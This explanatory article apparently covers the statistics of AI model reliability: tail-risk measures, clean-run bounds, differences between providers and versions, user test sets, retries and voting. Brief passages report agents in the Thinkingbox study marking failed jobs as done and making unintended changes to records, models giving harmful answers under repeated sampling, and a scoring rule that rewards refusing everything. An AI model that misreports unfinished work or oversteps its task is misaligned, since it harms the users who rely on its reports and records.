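| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
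| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, as 5% of the prompts times their average, divided by the mean for all prompts. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total came from about 45 prompts, compared with a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. For safer models, the average is a poorer guide to how bad a bad answer is.

However, using CVaR instead of the mean barely changed how the 11 models ranked. Only the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differed, and the model with the lowest mean also ranked best by CVaR. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their published results for the 11 models contain no such pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the closest averages, and their CVaRs differ by only 8%.

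The study also has limits that matter to a single user. Each model answered each prompt once, so the results can't separate risky prompts from unlucky runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the best-scoring model and one of the three judges. The harm score also doesn't penalise refusals, so a model can score well by refusing to answer.

### When the rare outcomes are gains

The extreme outcomes can also be good ones, as they were for single stocks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that uses questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The researchers gave 23 models and model variants the same news and prices for 1,367 events and asked for probabilities. They then simulated a $1 bet on each contract, choosing whichever side looked cheaper given the model's forecast.

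The average return is hard to estimate because most events returned little or nothing and a few returned a great deal. A $1 bet on a contract priced at 2 cents pays $50 if it wins, and if the price is fair, the standard deviation of the return is $7. Even after 1,000 independent bets like this, the average return is uncertain by 43 cents either way.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average return, at 98.2 cents per dollar. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 89 cents to $1.08, so it's unclear whether following its forecasts would make or lose money. The interval also overlapped those of all but one of the other models. Comparing the average of each model's worst 5% of bets (CVaR) doesn't help, because a losing bet loses exactly $1 and far more than 5% of bets lose, so the result is the same for every model.

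Yang and colleagues tried to adjust for volatility with the Sharpe ratio, the average profit divided by the standard deviation of returns. By this measure Claude Opus 4.1 fell to 14th, and o3 rose from fifth by average return to first. But every model lost money on average, and when average returns are negative, higher volatility raises the Sharpe ratio, so the adjusted ranking favoured volatile models. For example, if two models both lose an average of 4 cents per dollar, one with a standard deviation of $1 gets −0.04 and one with a standard deviation of $3 gets −0.013, which ranks higher.

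Accurate forecasts don't guarantee a profit either. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. A forecast of 45% is closer to the truth than one of 90%, but it leads the user to bet against the event and lose 10 cents per contract on average, while the forecast of 90% earns 10 cents. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show how to size bets so that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market profits on average, provided the market is liquid enough. They explicitly leave the control of large losses to others.

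A bettor can have a high average return and still lose everything. Yang and colleagues describe a forecaster that is always certain and nearly always right. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time, contracts cost 50 cents, and a user who trusts it stakes everything on each bet. The user's money grows by an average of 98% per bet, but the user has a 63% chance of losing it all within 100 bets.

### A tail measure or a hard limit

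CVaR averages the worst outcomes, so smaller losses elsewhere in the tail can offset one severe failure. This is reasonable when the losses are financial and the user can absorb them. It is harder to defend when a failure is irreversible, such as a fatal dose or the deletion of the only copy of a file. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep their severity-based safety score out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in the safety score as a violation of a hard constraint.

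A hospital could combine the two approaches by first excluding every model whose rate of dangerous orders might exceed one in 10,000, then choosing among the rest by average performance or cost. Abhishek and colleagues suggest a similar procedure that sets a maximum CVaR instead of a maximum failure rate.

A limit on severe failures needs to be paired with the share of requests the model completes, because otherwise the safest choice is an agent that refuses everything. Testing cannot show that a model's rate of severe failures is zero, so if an agent must never delete a file, it is better to withhold permission to delete files than to look for a model that has never deleted one.

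### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose that a severe failure has probability p in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
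|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 runs with no failures, or 473 runs if one fails. If GPT-6 Astra solved a task in all 20 Thinkingbox runs, the upper bound on its failure rate for that task is still 14%.

The agent in the earlier example saves $10 on each invoice it processes correctly and occasionally does $5,000 of damage. It breaks even if it does the damage once in 501 runs. After 300 clean runs, the user can't exclude with 95% confidence a damage rate of 0.99%, at which the agent would lose about $40 per run on average. Showing at the same confidence that the agent at least breaks even takes about 1,500 clean runs. If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that all 300 runs in a test will be clean.

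The formula also assumes that each run is an independent sample of the user's kind of work. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if some tasks always cause the failure and others never do, the test has sampled only 30 cases. The bound on the share of dangerous tasks is then 9.5% rather than 1%. Graders can also miss failures, and if they catch only half, the bound on the true failure rate doubles.

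In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much harmful behavior a single answer per request can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request at temperature 0, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B did no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but it gave harmful answers to more of the requests when each was answered 10,000 times.

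Few testers can collect 10,000 answers per request. Angell and colleagues developed a statistical method that gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary runs without a failure would rule out only rates above 0.6%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is more useful to developers and safety testers than to customers. They also found that harmless changes of wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one request may therefore be little help in predicting the probability for the next, although estimates over a set of requests predicted average and worst-case harm on new ones fairly accurately.

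### Noisy estimates and disputed losses

CVaR over the worst 5% uses only one result in 20, so estimating it takes far more data than estimating an average. Suppose model D's 1% chance of losing $1,000 applies independently to every run, which makes its true CVaR $200. A tester who makes 100 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no loss and estimating CVaR at $0. The tester also has a 37% chance of seeing one loss, which gives the correct estimate, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which gives an estimate of at least $400. Even with 901 prompts, Abhishek and colleagues could separate only 80% of their model pairs by CVaR with 95% confidence.

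The result also depends on who sets the losses. On the log-risk scale, an answer with a harm score of 0.9999 counts as twice as bad as one with 0.99, although the scores differ by 1%. Llama 3.1 405B's CVaR is five times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this scale, but only 1.3 times as high on the original scale. Both scales rank the two models in the same order, but nothing in the data determines which ratio is right. Chen and colleagues also point out that the same toxicity score might be unacceptable in an office conversation and fine in historical research.

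Conformal methods partly address the problem of noise. They use a sample of past cases to set limits that should hold for new cases from the same source, without assumptions about how the model works. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies related techniques to the choice of a prompt, the standing instructions that an organisation adds to each request. In its example, a firm wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies will have a toxicity score below 0.05. The firm tests 25 candidate prompts on a sample of real requests and calculates an upper bound on the risk for each. It discards every prompt whose bound is too high and picks the most helpful of the rest. If none remains, it needs a better prompt or more data.

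Chen and colleagues control CVaR itself, with human ratings as the standard. For each request, the model writes several candidate answers and a cheap automatic scorer rates them. The system discards the answers that score above a threshold and declines to reply if none is left. To set the threshold, human raters score the candidate answers to a sample of n requests. The researchers then choose the most permissive threshold at which the following bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, stays below the user's limit:

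upper bound = estimated CVaR + z × (estimated standard deviation / √n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.64. The estimate uses the worst answer that survives for each request, so the guarantee holds whichever surviving answer the system sends. It holds even if the automatic scorer often disagrees with the human raters, though a poor scorer makes the system discard more good answers.

This improves on a bare estimate, but the guarantee becomes exact only as the number of rated requests grows very large, and that limitation matters most for rare disasters. In the 37% of 100-run tests where model D shows no loss, the formula would give a standard deviation of zero and an upper bound of $0. Model D also breaks the method's assumptions because so many of its losses are identical. The 3/n rule better reflects the uncertainty here. If no loss can exceed $1,000, then 100 runs without a loss give an upper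 bound of $590 on CVaR.

Chen and colleagues also describe more cautious bounds that are valid for small samples. With 1,000 rated requests and 95% confidence, the simplest bound must allow for an extra 4.3% of answers getting the worst possible rating. Those answers would make up 86% of a 5% tail, so the bound on CVaR can never be lower than 86% of the maximum. Other bounds are tighter, but none can provide information about disasters that the sample doesn't contain.

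Conformal methods don't settle whose losses to use, either. If the ratings come from office workers, the guarantee covers only what office workers find offensive. The guarantee also requires the sample to resemble the requests the system will later receive. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cases where the requests change, but a user who switches to another version of the model after calibrating a system has to collect new ratings and recalibrate.

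## The version, provider and kind of work a user is tied to

A measured average or calibrated limit applies to the setup the testers used. A user's own setup may give better or worse results, and sending more requests doesn't average out that difference. Run-to-run luck can even out over 1,000 requests, but a user usually sends them all to one provider and one model version, with one set of instructions and in one field of work.

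### Why more requests don't remove it

Suppose that each user's deployment has its own true success rate, and that these rates have a standard deviation of σ_d around the average for all users. Within one deployment, single results have a standard deviation of σ_w, which covers both the luck of which task comes up and the luck of how the run goes. A user who makes m independent requests shares the same deployment effect across all of them, so only the second kind of luck averages out:

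variance of the user's success rate = σ_d² + σ_w²/m

For pass/fail results with a success rate near 50%, σ_w is 50 percentage points. If σ_d is 5 points:

| Requests (m) | Run noise, σ_w/√m | Deployment effect, σ_d | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 5 points | 50.2 points |
| 10 | 15.8 | 5 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 |

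For the traveller with one request, the deployment effect is negligible. After 100 requests it adds as much uncertainty as run noise, and after 1,000 it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. The portfolio formula applies here too, with a correlation between requests of σ_d²/(σ_d² + σ_w²), or about 1%, which is too small to notice by comparing a few requests.

The firm with 10,000 varied requests and a 70% model could expect run noise of only 46 failures, or $920. A deployment effect with a σ_d of 5 points adds a standard deviation of 500 failures, or $10,000. But this effect stays the same long enough for the firm to measure it, and the firm can often change provider or software if the result is poor.

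### Field of work

The largest lasting differences often come from the kind of work. Li and colleagues divided the 507 Thinkingbox tasks into five fields of about 100 tasks each. The last column of this table gives estimates of σ_d for a user who works in only one field. Each estimate is the standard deviation of a model's five field scores, after subtracting the variation expected from the limited number of tasks.

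| Model | Retail | Car insurance | Travel booking | Bank IT support | Consulting support | Spread between fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 70.6% | 66.2% | 10 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 62.7% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 54.6% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 59.1% | 57.5% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 46.6% | 55.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2% | 50.8% | 61.8% | 41.4% | 51.6% | 15 |
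| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.6% | 8.3% | 21.1% | 35.7% | 27.8% | 22 |

These spreads are rough estimates because they come from only five fields, but most are larger than the 5 points assumed above. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32.09% over all the tasks, but a shop would get 68.62% and a car insurer 8.30%.

The best model also depends on the field. Kimi K3 did best on retail, GPT-5.4 on travel booking, and Claude Opus 5 on the other three. Kimi K3's lead over Claude Opus 5 on retail is too small to matter, because it is only 1.5 points and each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. But GPT-5.4's 18-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on travel booking is much too large to be luck in the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5 has the highest overall average, so a hotel company that chose its model by the average would have missed the best one for travel booking.

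Li and colleagues suggest that models did best on retail because they are more familiar with its standard procedures. Task length alone doesn't explain the pattern. Car insurance had the lowest average score across the 14 models that the researchers hadn't trained, although its tasks need only 4.7 actions on average, compared with 4.4 for retail and 8.8 for travel booking. The policy for car insurance is 2,471 words long, compared with 945 for retail, but the travel policy is longer still.

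A new version can help one field much more than another. Claude Opus 5 scored 12 points higher than Opus 4.6 on retail and 57 points higher on car insurance. An insurer that rejected Opus 4.6 after a fair trial would have good reason to try Opus 5, while a retailer still using Opus 4.6 would gain much less by switching.

### Providers

The developer of an open model publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Many companies therefore sell access to the same model, often at different prices and speeds. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, received so many complaints about other companies' versions that it began testing them.

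Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests in which the model may need to make a tool call, a structured instruction to software such as a search or a database. One measure is the share of tool calls that have the required format. These are some of the results from November 2025 for two versions of the model:

| Provider | Well-formed tool calls, Kimi K2 0905 | Well-formed tool calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
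|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A provider that served one version of a model perfectly could serve another poorly, so its good record with an earlier model is weak evidence of how well it will serve a new one.

If 28% of an agent's tool calls are malformed and the errors are independent, it has only a 19% chance of making five good calls in a row. An agent that can correct a rejected call will do better. Six of the setups Moonshot tested with Kimi K2 0905 had between 72% and 76% well-formed calls, which suggests that their errors shared a cause. If so, switching from one of these setups to another would have made little difference.

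Moonshot also checks whether the model makes tool calls on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's own service. Groq's calls were all well-formed, but its agreement score was 69.5%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. Nebius scored 50.6% and made about half as many calls as Moonshot's service. Some disagreement is normal, since Moonshot's service averaged only 84% agreement with itself across repeated runs.

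The causes of differences between providers are often mundane. Moonshot AI advises providers to use the right software versions, label earlier tool calls in the correct format for the model, and block output that breaks the required format. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the project behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, which convert a conversation into the text the model reads. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd benchmark scores users reported to wrong randomness settings. The company's newer set of checks includes a mathematics test with very long answers, because short tests can miss faults in a provider's memory handling and damage from storing the model's weights less precisely.

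Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when other providers look bad. But the research organisation Epoch AI also found large differences between providers. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, it ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, changing only the provider and averaging four runs for each. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through the best providers and below 40% through the worst.

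Much of that gap came from failed requests. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut long answers short. Epoch AI retried a request up to three times after an error. If it still failed, Epoch AI counted it as wrong, which it wouldn't normally do when scoring a model. A user who could see the error and wait would lose less than the scores imply. But someone who received a truncated answer without an error message might not know anything was wrong.

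Results also depend on how a user reaches a provider. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, the setting for reasoning effort didn't arrive, so an open OpenAI model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one that most providers offer. Epoch AI also found that providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so early adopters face a greater risk of a badly served model.

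### Faults and changes that users don't see

Even a user who never changes provider or model can get a different deployment. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

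The routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. Suppose that the wrong server cut success from 70% to 50%. If 16% of users were stuck on it, the average would fall only to 66.8%, but those users would lose the full 20 points. The standard deviation between users from this fault alone would be 7.3 points, more than the σ_d of 5 assumed earlier. At the original 0.8%, the average would fall by less than 0.2 points, which almost no benchmark could detect.

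Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the problem and that it relied too heavily on noisy ones. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which also helped hide the fault. Misrouting was much rarer on other providers' services, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

In spring 2026 the model stayed the same but the software around it changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming agent, Claude Code, to three changes:

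- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the agent faster. It reversed this on April 7 after complaints.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. After that, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
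- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep messages short. A later evaluation found a 3% drop for two versions of Claude Opus, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

None of these changes affected companies that used Claude directly through the API, so a benchmark run that way would not have detected them. The bug affected only people who returned to old sessions, so two programmers with the same subscription could have had very different experiences for two weeks if only one of them left sessions idle during long breaks and then resumed them.

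### What daily tests can show

Daily testing might catch such changes sooner. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of about 100 short everyday tests, such as reading a transit map, identifying a bird or decoding a word. Running all the tests once on every model costs about $50. The team runs most models once a day and the more expensive ones less often.

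Over two weeks in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Sol was ahead on August 17 and GPT-5.5 on August 23 and 26. Ordinary variation between runs could easily produce such reversals, which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take as a sign that models may improve and deteriorate after release. If a quarter of the variance is within tasks, as in many of the programming tests described earlier, the difference between two models' scores on one day has a standard deviation of about 3 points. A model that is truly 1 point worse would score higher on more than a third of days.

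The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most. But they can't read images, so they took only the roughly 35 text tests. Scores from fewer tests are noisier, even if the models are just as steady as the others.

An earlier trial seemed to detect a real change in a model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on July 26 and fell behind two other models the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model since its release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the alteration may explain the fall, but luck would also produce a small drop after a record high. Several runs a day would have helped to separate the two explanations.

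### Wording and agent software

Luck with wording can be temporary or lasting. A person who words each request differently averages over many wordings, while a company that uses one prompt for a year is stuck with whatever advantage or disadvantage its wording brings.

The effect varies widely between tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models on the science questions and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences weren't statistically significant. Gupta found a larger effect with agents doing tasks such as booking flights and handling orders. Their success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when he reworded the requests, added irrelevant details and had the user correct themselves partway through. The drop was 14 more failures in 160 runs, and the test used only 20 tasks and an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

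Rabanser and colleagues gave each of their agents five rewordings of every task. Models differed more in their sensitivity to wording than in their sensitivity to technical faults, and the newest models were generally only modestly better. The robustness score uses only average accuracy, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If a new wording breaks five tasks and fixes five others, the score is perfect, but the agent now fails a company whose recurring job is one of the five broken tasks.

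Agent software often matters more than wording. It supplies the model's instructions and tools and controls what happens after an error. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Epoch AI found that changing only this software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. When a buyer compares two models scored with different agent software, the difference in scores may therefore come from the software. Rabanser and colleagues used one agent design per benchmark and warn that another could lead to qualitatively different conclusions about reliability.

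More elaborate software isn't necessarily better. Gupta compared a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, with one that also reviews its own failures. On the altered requests, the simple agent succeeded in 90.0% of runs and the other in 86.3%. The difference is only three runs in 80, too small to show that the review step does harm, but it is a reason to test the step before adding it.

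### A test set of the user's own

A user can measure most of these effects together by running a small, fixed set of their own tasks. The best source of tasks is a random sample of past requests whose right results the user knows. The user writes a pass/fail rule for each task, then runs the set through the same product, provider, instructions and tools they use for real work. They save every result with the date and any version information the provider gives, and rerun the set on a schedule and after any announced change.

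With such a set of tasks, a user can estimate the success rate on their own work and detect a change between two dates. The table assumes a success rate of about 70%, one run per task on each date and the usual 95% confidence level.

| Purpose | 50 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for success on the user's work | ±12.7 points | ±6.4 points |
| Change that stands out, new tasks on each date | 18.0 | 9.0 |
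| Change that stands out, same tasks, ICC of 0.5 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Change that stands out, same tasks, ICC of 0.75 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Repeating the same tasks helps because their fixed differences in difficulty cancel out, leaving only the within-task variance:

standard deviation of the change = √(2 × within-task variance / number of tasks)

The user then multiplies this by 1.96 to get the smallest change that stands out. If the real drop is exactly that size, the measured drop has only a 50% chance of being large enough to stand out. For an 80% chance, the real drop has to be about 1.4 times as large. With an ICC of 0.5, that is 18 points for 50 tasks and 9 points for 200.

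Fifty tasks are enough to reveal a provider that halves a model's score, and 200 would probably reveal the largest differences between agent software. Reliably detecting a 3-point drop like the one Anthropic found would take about 1,800 tasks with one run per task.

Counting the tasks that changed in each direction is often more informative than comparing the two scores. If nothing has changed in the deployment, a task that switches result is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail. If eight of 50 tasks start failing and one starts passing, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only 3.9% of the time, so the user should investigate. If nine start failing and four start passing, the score still falls by 10 points, but the probability is 27%.

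A user can also combine several days of results. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code itself. To detect a change, the tracker needs a difference of about 13.8 points with one day's results, 4.8 points with 350 results and 2.3 points with 1,400. If the same 50 tasks run every day, a week of results helps much more with detecting a change than with estimating success on other work. At an ICC of 0.5, a week of results reduces the margin of error for other work only from 12.7 to 9.6 points.

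Frequent checks also produce false alarms, about 18 a year for a daily test of an unchanged deployment at the 95% standard, so it is sensible to rerun the set before switching provider. It is also sensible to take the starting score from several runs, because a single lucky one makes later results look like a decline.

Small sets of tasks mislead most when the user divides them further. A set of fifty tasks split evenly across five kinds of work has only ten of each, so the margin of error for one kind is about 28 points.

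Hand-picked tasks can also mislead the user. If the user chooses tasks that the current model has just completed, the score will tend to fall on the next run, as it did when Sediqin and colleagues repeated recorded passes. If the user chooses the model's memorable failures, the next version will seem better than it is. Easy tasks can give false comfort, because 50 passes out of 50 are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

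Easy tasks are still useful for detecting faults. A task that has passed 20 times in a row is unlikely to fail by chance, so several such tasks failing on the same day is strong evidence of a fault. A user could run a few of them often and use the random sample to estimate how well the model does their work.

The test also has to resemble the way the user works. A script that opens a new session every night would never have triggered the Claude Code bug, which occurred only after a session had sat idle for an hour. The script could also have reached a healthy server in August 2025 while the user's conversation was stuck on a faulty one. To catch faults like these, the user has to include some long or interrupted sessions in the test and record failures in real work.

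## When retries and second models reduce the risk

A user with a single request can spread the risk by running the same model again or asking a second one. The benefit depends on how much the attempts have in common and whether the user can recognize the right result.

### What a retry removes

Suppose a user can tell whether a run succeeded and tries again if it didn't. If the model solves the task with probability pᵢ and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. With five attempts, this chance rises to 83% for a task the model solves 30% of the time, but stays at zero for a task it never solves.

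One retry makes a difference only if the first run fails and the second succeeds, which has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of this over all tasks is the within-task variance, so:

gain from one checked retry = within-task variance

For GLM-5.1 in *AgentLens*, this is 12.8 points. The imaginary model B would gain 21 points and model A nothing.

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same average score in the Thinkingbox tests, but 20 attempts raised Kimi K3 from 57.37% to 93.89% and GPT-6 Astra to only 71.01%.

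Each failure also makes the next attempt less promising, because it is evidence that the task is one the model can't do. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after j failures (one or more) is:

p × (1 − ICC) / (1 + (j − 1) × ICC)

| Failures so far | GPT-5.4's next attempt succeeds | GPT-6 Astra's next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 58% |
| 1 | 29% | 9% |
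| 2 | 19% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |

If an attempt and its check together cost $2 and a finished task is worth $10, another attempt pays for itself on average only when its chance of success is above 20%. In that case, the user should try GPT-5.4 twice and Astra once.

Coding agents tend to resemble Astra. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs by four combinations of model and agent software. The ICC was between 0.71 and 0.82, so repeated attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way.

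They also tested whether abandoning unpromising runs early saves money. They applied several prediction methods, including a small language model trained for the purpose, to the first 20,000 tokens of each run. The methods could recognise hard tasks to some extent, but given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, they picked the successful one only about half the time. With a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, letting each run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting, for all four combinations. It is therefore usually better to let a run finish before trying again.

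Starting from scratch also discards useful work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system that stopped runs it predicted would fail and let the next attempt keep the edits already made. This raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%.

### Why retries need a checker

In the Thinkingbox tests, most failures looked like completed work. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 80.88% of them, the agent took at least one action that changes records, then ended by marking the job as done without asking a question. In 67.24%, the last tool response also contained no error message. The same models succeeded in 41,827 runs. Even if all of those looked complete too, a user who accepted every complete-looking run would have been right only 39% of the time.

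Retries are only as good as the check that decides when to stop. Suppose that a model solves a task 70% of the time and the user retries until a check accepts the result. If the check accepts every right result and a share f of wrong ones, an accepted result is right with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3f):

| Wrong results that the check accepts | Accepted results that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
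| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 81%, about the share that looked complete in Thinkingbox | 74% |
| All | 70% |

Retries can do harm on a task that the model never solves. If the check accepts 10% of wrong results, there is a 41% chance that it will accept at least one of five wrong attempts. The user then gets a wrong result that passed the check, instead of seeing that the model failed.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how the benefit of checking which questions need a second model shrinks as the check gets worse. A cheap model answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to an expensive model if the answers disagreed too much. At first, this check had a 90% chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one, and the system scored 12.1 points higher than one that spent the same amount but passed on questions at random. When Chen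 added noise until the check was barely better than guessing, the advantage fell to 1.2 points.

The best checks examine the result instead of the agent's account of it. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can have a computer verify a proof. Office work is harder to check. Thinkingbox's grader compares the company's records with a known correct outcome. A real company doesn't have a known correct outcome for a new request, but it can still check part of the result, such as whether a refund matches the order and whether any other customer's record changed.

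### Cost, delay and actions that can't be undone

Thinkingbox restores the original records before each attempt, but real users often can't, so their second attempt starts with any changes the first one made. In 43.30% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had made an extra, unintended change. An agent that refunds the wrong customer may issue the correct refund on its second attempt and still leave the company without the money from the first. Kimi K3's 93.89% is therefore an upper limit for a company whose agent works on live records.

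The usual remedy is to have the agent work on a copy of the records or prepare a draft, and to have the system apply the change only after a check. The traveller who sees the new itinerary before paying has this protection. The same approach works for emails, which can be saved as drafts, but not for phone calls.

Twenty attempts are also expensive. Based on the published averages, Kimi K3 used roughly 330,000 tokens per run on the hotel-booking tasks, mostly because it rereads the conversation and documents at every step. Twenty runs would use more than six million tokens. Running the attempts one after another keeps the customer waiting. Running them at the same time avoids the delay, but each attempt then needs its own copy of the records, and the user must be willing to pay for attempts that turn out to be unnecessary.

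### When variation between runs is useful

If results are easy to check and failed attempts do no damage, a user should prefer the less consistent of two models with the same average. The within-task variance that this user gains from one retry is exactly what a user loses who needs two successes in a row:

pass@2 − pass@1 = pass@1 − pass^2 = within-task variance

Developers can also use the variation between attempts to train a more reliable model. Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks of the same kind as Thinkingbox's. The model made eight attempts at each task, and the training reinforced what had worked. This method needs both successes and failures, so the researchers left out tasks that the model nearly always or almost never solved and replaced any group of eight attempts that all had the same result. The model's average on the benchmark rose from 51.70%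 to 60.78%.

Variation helps here because it sometimes lets the model solve a task it would otherwise fail. Making a model less consistent on tasks it always solves would only increase the number of retries.

### Voting among runs of the same model

A user without a checker can run the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose that every wrong run gives the same wrong answer. With five runs on a task that the model solves 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is:

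10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%

On a task the model solves 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, so it helps on tasks the model usually gets right and hurts on the others. It works better when the wrong answers are scattered. If no two wrong runs agree, two right answers out of five are enough to win, and the success rate on the 40% task rises to at least 66%.

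Across a whole benchmark, the gains and losses from voting partly cancel out. For a model with a 70% average and an ICC of 0.5, the beta-binomial model predicts that a majority vote among five runs would be right 72% of the time, if all wrong answers to a question are the same. That is only two percentage points better than a single run, at five times the cost.

Adding more votes doesn't eliminate the risk of a wrong majority. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, this risk approaches the chance that something the voters share pushes their accuracy below one half. Repeated runs of one model share the task, so a majority vote among even a million runs would still fail any task that the model solves less than half the time, if its wrong answers agree.

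In a comparison of ten prompting methods by Potamitis and colleagues, voting, which samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer, did worse than a single attempt. With a small OpenAI model, voting averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single line of reasoning averaged 0.28 at about a fifth of the cost. Voting's scores also varied more from run to run than those of any other method. But the six tests included writing sonnets and computer programs, where two good answers are rarely identical, so the result is weak evidence about voting on questions with one short answer.

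### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model can make the same mistakes as the first, even though it has different weights and often different training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

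Models from the same company or with the same underlying design were more likely to make the same mistakes. More accurate models were also more likely to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Buyers who pick the two best models available may therefore reduce their risk less than they expect.

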